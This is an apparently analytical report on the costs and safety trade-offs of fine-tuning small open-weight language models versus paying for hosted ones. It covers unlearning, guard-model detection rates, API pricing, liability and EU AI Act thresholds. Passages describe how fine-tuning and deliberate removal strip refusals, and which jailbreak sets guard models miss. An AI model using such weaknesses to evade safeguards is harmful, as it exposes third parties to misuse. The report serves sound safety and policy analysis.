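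Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original to discard. A higher α makes the knowledge harder to recover but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

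Those results come from small models with artificial tasks. When UNDO was used to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B, it slowed relearning but also lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar tradeoff between slowing relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute UNDO's result to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original pretraining. A company that already plans to distill a model could add unlearning first with little extra work, but this would protect only against misuse of the knowledge it chose to remove.

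### Assuming the safeguards will fail

A developer can also assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and measure how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

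This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the conclusion could go out of date. Attackers will have the same weights in five years, along with better data and fine-tuning methods. The test also concerned extreme risks, so a company can't use it to judge whether a fine-tuned copy would help a customer commit fraud.

### Guard models

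A guard model is separate from the main model, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't weaken it, and it can still screen requests and answers after the main model has lost its refusals. In DeepSeek's hosted service, outside checks consisting of a keyword list and a review system cut R1's unsafe answers by about two-thirds.

However, guard models miss many harmful prompts. Ham and colleagues tested two guard models and their own refusal teacher on several sets of harmful prompts. This table gives the F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

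| Harmful prompts | Llama-Guard-3-8B | OpenAI's moderation service | Refusal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.1% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 88.7% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| Toxic-chat | 57.0% | 44.4% | 87.0% |
| GCG jailbreaks | 89.7% | 81.0% | 92.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks | 9.3% | 52.2% | 82.1% |

Llama-Guard-3-8B did well on plain harmful requests and on one kind of jailbreak, but it scored only 9.3% on AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks, so it probably missed nearly all of them. The refusal teacher looks much better overall, though its developers ran the test and had trained it on other prompts from BeaverTails. These scores cover requests only. A guard model that also reads the answers has a second chance to catch a disguised request, because harmful content is usually easier to see in an answer.

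Even a guard model that scores well can raise many more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests to a customer service chatbot are harmful, and a guard model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will stop 9 harmful requests and about 200 harmless ones. The company could set the model to flag fewer requests, but the model would then miss more of the harmful ones.

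A guard can be larger than the small model it protects. At two bytes per parameter, a student with 2 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, and a guard with 8 billion needs another 16. The guard also needs roughly four times as much computation for each token it reads. It adds less delay than this ratio implies, because a model can process all the tokens of a text at once when reading, which is much faster than writing.

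The delay also depends on what the company checks. It can screen a request while the student starts writing, which adds little waiting time. To check a whole answer before showing any of it, the company has to wait until the student finishes. It could instead show the answer immediately and retract it if necessary, as DeepSeek does, but the user may already have read it.

A guard model protects only deployers who keep it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who download an open-weight model can remove the code that prevents harmful uses. A company can stop its customers from removing the guard by running both the guard and the student model on its own servers. If it ships both in a phone app, a determined customer can delete the guard and keep the student.

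## What a small model costs once safety is counted

In late 2026, the cheapest safety-trained models that labs sell cost only about twice as much to use as a small open model running on a rented graphics card. That saving leaves little money for guard models, repairs and retesting. A fine-tuned small model can still save a company a lot if it replaces a much larger one, and some companies have good reasons other than price to run their own.

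The company can fine-tune a small open model, fine-tune the same model and add safety work, or pay for API access to a safety-trained model. We compare these options assuming 1,000 tokens per request and 500 per answer.

### What the labs charge

These are the vendors' list prices in November 2026. OpenAI's come from its published rates, Haiku's from Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 5.5*, and Meta's and Google's from Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices.

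| Model | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.50 | $350 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $3,500 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $5,250 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $7,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $28,000 |

Two models with the same token price can still cost very different amounts to use, because many models generate hidden reasoning before they answer and the customer pays for those tokens. An extra 500 tokens of reasoning per request would raise the $350 to $600. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured the cost per task on its own benchmark, and Willison reports that it ranged from $0.04 to $0.25 for Haiku, depending on the reasoning level the user chose. Luna cost $0.07 to $0.10 per task.

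Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic discounts batches by 50%, and OpenAI discounts background requests by 30% if it has up to two hours to finish them and by 40% if it has up to eight. Both also charge about 90% less for parts of a prompt that the customer sends repeatedly.

### What running a small model costs

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) estimates the cost of running a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on an A100 graphics card that rents for $2.50 an hour. Dividing the rent by the card's measured speed gives about $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.23 per million output tokens, or $165 per million requests. The paper calls this about 65 times cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost $3 and $15 for the same amounts of input and output. The fine-tuned model is only about twice as cheap as Luna or Haiku 5.5.

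The $165 figure is based on a card that is always busy. A rented card costs the same when it's idle, so the cost per request depends heavily on traffic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the cost of a million output tokens on one H100, a faster card assumed to cost $4 an hour. The tokens cost $7.96 when the card handled one request at a time and $0.063 when it handled many at once.

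*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) estimates the cost at different levels of traffic for 512-token requests and 256-token answers. At one request per second, a card costing $6.98 an hour produces output tokens for about $7.60 per million. That was cheaper than the $12 Google charged for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the paper concludes that self-hosting can pay off even with very little traffic. But Luna would handle a million of these shorter requests for about $179. The card would have to handle about 11 requests per second, day and night, to match that price.

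The less an H100 costs to rent, the fewer requests per second it needs to match Luna on cost. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the card would need about four requests per second.

Price cuts have made even recent comparisons out of date. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (September 2026), a paper about a large conversational assistant, estimates annual costs of about $6 million through a proprietary interface and $200,000 for self-hosting, not counting engineers' time. The model that coordinates the assistant reads about 8,000 tokens and writes 200 per call, with up to three calls per turn and roughly ten million turns a year. At Luna's price, those calls would cost about $27,000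 a year. The comparison is rough, because the $200,000 also covers a second model that writes the answers, and Luna might not do the job as well. Even so, using a proprietary interface no longer looks 30 times as expensive as self-hosting.

Small companies can run models on consumer graphics cards. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts electricity at $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens for typical workloads, and hardware at another $0.01 to $0.05 if it lasts two years. Its example is a small team that uses 30 million tokens a day. With two input tokens for every output token, Luna would cost this team about $7 a day. Self-hosting could therefore save it at most about $2,600 a year, which would pay for very little safety work.

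### What the interface price includes

A company that runs its own model takes over several jobs from the vendor.

| Job | Paid interface | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The vendor does it before release | The company must preserve or repair it when fine-tuning |
| Monitoring | The vendor can watch for faults across all customers | The company must keep logs and have someone read them |
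| Abuse detection | The vendor can spot patterns and close accounts | The company must build this, and sees only its own users |
| Updates | The vendor replaces old models on its own schedule | The company chooses when to switch, then has to repeat the tuning |
| Retesting | The company should test its prompts on each new model | The company must test after every fine-tune |

Anthropic says it tested Haiku 5.5 extensively for safety, security and reliability, and publishes results in a system card. This is a vendor's statement about its own product, so a careful buyer would send the same few hundred harmful requests to Haiku and to the fine-tuned open model and compare the responses.

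*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly argues that, when AI is used to find software flaws, open weights replace the API bill with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and evaluation. A cheaper model can raise the total cost if people have to check more of its wrong answers. The same could easily happen in customer service. Suppose one extra request in 1,000 needs a minute of an employee's time, at $30 an hour. That adds $500 per million requests, more than Luna's whole bill.

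Retesting is one of the cheaper jobs. Suppose a company tests a model on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests and has GPT-6.2 Astra judge the answers, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 200 per answer. The judging would cost $16. Even with three training runs and much longer judgments, the computing would cost a few hundred dollars at most. The main expense is the person who writes the tests, reads doubtful answers and decides what to do when a model fails.

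Fine-tuning is also cheap. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* puts the cost at $50 to $80, including about $40 to generate the training data. A manager may therefore wonder why a model that cost $80 to tune needs $30,000 of safety work.

Companies now have fewer ways to get a fine-tuned model through a paid interface. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing users can start new training runs only until January 6, 2027, according to *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum post quoting the company's notice. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, which is still available, costs $2,400 per million requests, almost seven times as much as Luna. For many companies, the realistic choice is therefore between a fine-tuned open model and a closed model with good instructions.

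Fine-tuning saves some tokens because the model no longer needs long instructions in every prompt. If Luna needs 4,000 extra tokens of instructions, they add $400 per million requests at full price, but only about $40 if OpenAI can reuse them from its cache. The saving therefore matters mostly when the instructions keep changing.

### When safety work pays for itself

The saving per request is

s = interface price − self-hosting cost − guard cost

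Published prices for guard models are hard to find, so this estimate uses a guard about the size of Qwen3-8B, at the same cost per token. Processing the request and the answer, 1,500 tokens in total, costs $75 per million requests. Adding the $165 for the main model brings the cost of self-hosting to $240, which is $110 less than Luna or Haiku.

Suppose the company also spends $30,000 on safety work, roughly two months' work by an engineer who costs $180,000 a year. The number of requests needed to recover a fixed cost F is

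N = F/s

At a saving of $110 per million, that is 273 million requests.

The extra harmful answers also have a cost. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, and Δ the difference in harmful compliance between the company's model and the interface. The saving disappears if the average cost of an extra harmful answer reaches

H = s/(q·Δ)

If 0.1% of requests are harmful and the company's model complies with them 10 percentage points more often, a million requests produce 100 extra harmful answers. If each of those answers costs $1.10, they cancel the $110 saving.

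The result would have been very different six months earlier. This table keeps the self-hosting and guard costs the same and changes only Luna's price. According to Willison, Luna started at $1 and $6 per million tokens in June. OpenAI cut the price to $0.20 and $1.20 on July 30 and released GPT-6 Luna at the current price in September.

| Luna's price in 2026 | Interface cost per million requests | Saving | Requests needed to recover $30,000 | Harm that cancels the saving |
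|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | $4,000 | $3,760 | 8 million | $37.60 per answer |
| July 30 | $800 | $560 | 54 million | $5.60 per answer |
| September onward | $350 | $110 | 273 million | $1.10 per answer |

The estimate of self-hosting costs could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the investment still wouldn't pay off for most companies. Even if self-hosting and the guard were both free, the saving would be only $350 per million requests. Recovering $30,000 would take 86 million requests, and the saving would disappear if each extra harmful answer caused $3.50 of harm.

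The case for a small model is much stronger when it replaces a large one. A company that would otherwise need GPT-6.2 Sol saves $6,760 per million requests and recovers the $30,000 after 4.4 million requests. This comparison is the relevant one when a task is too hard for Luna but narrow enough for a fine-tuned small model to learn. The saving also leaves the company enough money to do the safety work properly.

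The guard seems to be good value on computing cost alone. Suppose a fine-tuned model complies with a quarter of the 1,000 harmful requests in every million. It then gives 250 harmful answers, and a guard that catches 60% of them stops 150. At $75 per million requests, the guard costs 50 cents per harmful answer stopped. However, false alarms may cost more than the computing. At the 2% false-alarm rate in the previous section's example, even one cent of lost goodwill per wrongly blocked request adds up to about $200 per million requests.

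### An internal tool and a public chatbot

The same prices lead to different decisions for different products. This table compares a tool that sorts a company's own invoices with a chatbot that anyone can use. Both receive requests of the same size, and the other figures are assumptions.

| | Invoice tool | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Share that are harmful | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
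| Rise in harmful compliance | 1 point | 10 points |
| Extra harmful answers | 1 in 100 years | 10,000 per year |
| Saving with a guard, if the card is always busy | $110 per year | $11,000 per year |
| Harm that cancels the saving | $11,000 per answer | $1.10 per answer |

The invoice tool needs hardly any safety work because it almost never receives a harmful request, and fine-tuning on narrow tasks usually does little damage to safety behavior. The company could skip the guard and rent a GPU for about 66 hours a year, which would cost $165. Haiku with the batch discount would cost $175. The $10 difference is too small to matter, so the company can choose whichever option sorts invoices better or keeps the data where the company wants it.

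For the chatbot, Luna costs $35,000 a year. Self-hosting with a guard costs $24,000 if the cards are always busy, but chatbot use drops at night. If the cards are busy only half the time, self-hosting costs $48,000. To match Luna's cost, they have to average about 69% of capacity over the day and night. The $30,000 of safety work is extra, and some of it will recur whenever the company tunes a new model.

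The chatbot's extra harmful answers are also the least certain part of the calculation. If fine-tuning raises compliance with harmful requests by 22 points, the median for the varied instructions in Cao and colleagues' experiments, 50 cents of harm per extra harmful answer is enough to cancel the saving. A chatbot for teenagers or people in distress might receive far more harmful requests than one in 1,000. But a company that can route simple questions to its own model and the rest to an interface may get much of the saving with much less risk.

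### Why companies still use open models

Use of open models has grown even though the cheapest closed models now cost so little. Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle and Yue (2025) found open models handled about 20% of its tokens. The open models achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching to open models wherever it made sense would cut spending by over 70%, saving about $25 billion a year.

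That estimate compares prices and performance without subtracting spending on safety work or harm from weaker refusals, so the true benefit is probably smaller. The price gap has also changed since then, at least for the simplest work.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's data, found that open models accounted for about a third of tokens by late 2025, with Chinese models reaching nearly 30% in some weeks. The investor Tunguz calculated that open models' share was 69.1% in June 2026, counting only models named in OpenRouter's data. The methods differ, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Tunguz acknowledges that OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models.

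OpenRouter's data leave out models that companies run themselves, the most relevant ones here. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the sharing site Hugging Face hosts over 200,000 text-generation models, but a download doesn't show whether anyone uses the model, or for what. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that people have fine-tuned thousands of open models to disable their safeguards. Nobody seems to have counted how many others lost some of their safety by accident.

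Privacy is probably the best reason to self-host. A hospital or law firm may be unwilling, or not allowed, to send its records to another company. OpenAI will process data in a chosen region for 10% more, but the data still leave the customer's machines. For such users the API price hardly matters, and the sensible comparison is between a small model with safety work and one without.

Control is another reason to choose an open model, because a vendor can retire a hosted model or raise its price. Google, for example, scheduled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon to double on December 1, from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20. Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it indefinitely, but an unchanged copy gets no safety updates.

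Open models also help people who never use them by forcing down the price of closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked cheap Chinese open-weight models to pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. In August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described customers switching to cheaper Chinese models. If this competition helped lower Luna's price, open models have made safety-trained models affordable to more companies, but have also removed much of the financial reason to choose a small open model.

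*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a broader defense, arguing that people can easily get around the safeguards on closed models, so keeping the weights secret offers little protection against deliberate misuse, and that open weights make it cheaper for outsiders to study failures and build defenses. The argument has some merit. Outside researchers could measure the safety of DeepSeek's students because anyone can download them. But the argument is about deliberate misuse, and it does little for an ordinary customer whose chatbot has stopped refusing harmful requests because its owner fine-tuned it and never checked whether it was still safe.

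### Who pays for harmful answers

When a company saves money on safety, someone else often suffers the harm. Suppose the public chatbot's owner runs a fine-tuned model without a guard or any safety work. This saves $18,500 a year compared with Luna if the cards are always busy. Suppose also that one of the 10,000 extra harmful answers helps a criminal steal $50,000 from a stranger who has never used the chatbot, and that the owner spends $1,000 dealing with complaints.

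The owner comes out $17,500 ahead, while everyone together, including the victim, is $32,500 worse off. A competitor that paid for a safer model would have higher costs and no benefit it could show customers. Probably no one would ever trace the theft to the chatbot, so the owner wouldn't learn that the decision was bad.

This example may exaggerate the harm, since the criminal might have found the same help elsewhere. Researchers haven't measured how often harmful answers lead to real losses, so nobody can say whether the average loss is closer to $5, as in this example, or to a fraction of a cent. If it is a fraction of a cent, the unsafe model would be the better choice for everyone.

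Legal liability would change the owner's decision. If the owner had to compensate the victim, the unguarded model would cost far more than it saved. A guard that stopped 60% of the extra harmful answers would cost $7,500 a year and reduce the expected payment from $50,000 to $20,000, but Luna would still be cheapest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly concludes that, in general, greater liability makes a profit-seeking deployer spend more on checking its AI. But liability works only if someone can trace the harm to the model, which is often impossible for fraud or malware.

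Another possibility is to make the original developer liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to other companies. If the provider had to pay for accidents at those companies, it would want them to invest at least a minimum amount in safety. However, it might easily pass the cost on to them through higher access fees.

This arrangement doesn't fit open weights well, because a developer that gives its model away has no access fee to raise and can't cut off a careless user. Making the developer pay for every accident might persuade it to stop releasing models, which would hurt hospitals and researchers who use them responsibly. It seems fairer to put most of the responsibility on the company that fine-tuned and deployed the model, since that company decides whether to test it.

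### What EU law asks of people who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible after someone fine-tunes such a model. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines, under which a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

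In practice, the European Commission judges this mainly by computing power. Its *General FAQ* explains that a modifier becomes a provider when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The FAQ describes such cases as exceptional. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

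Almost no fine-tuning comes close to the limit. Fine-tuning uses roughly as much computation per token as the original training, so a company would have to fine-tune on about a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion, while a set of 1,000 examples with 200 tokens each contains only 200,000. Even to reach the lower fallback limit, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 700 billion tokens, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

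Some small models fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a quarter of that.

The amount of computation used to fine-tune a model is a poor measure of how much safety it has lost. In the experiments on harmless data, training on 100 examples was sometimes enough to make a model comply with most harmful requests, while much longer training on exam questions did almost no damage. A company could therefore accidentally remove most of a model's refusals without taking on any of a provider's duties.

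There is a good argument for a high threshold, though. If every fine-tune made someone a provider, a small business that taught a model to sort invoices would face paperwork meant for companies that train models from scratch. A lighter duty, such as testing a public-facing model after each fine-tune and keeping the results, would match the risk better and require little computing.

The Commission's threshold determines only who has a model provider's duties. The AI Act has separate rules for certain uses, such as screening job applicants, and these can apply to a company whether or not it has changed the model. Consumer protection and negligence law may also apply, so a company that fine-tunes a model for the public could still be sued even if it stays under the threshold.
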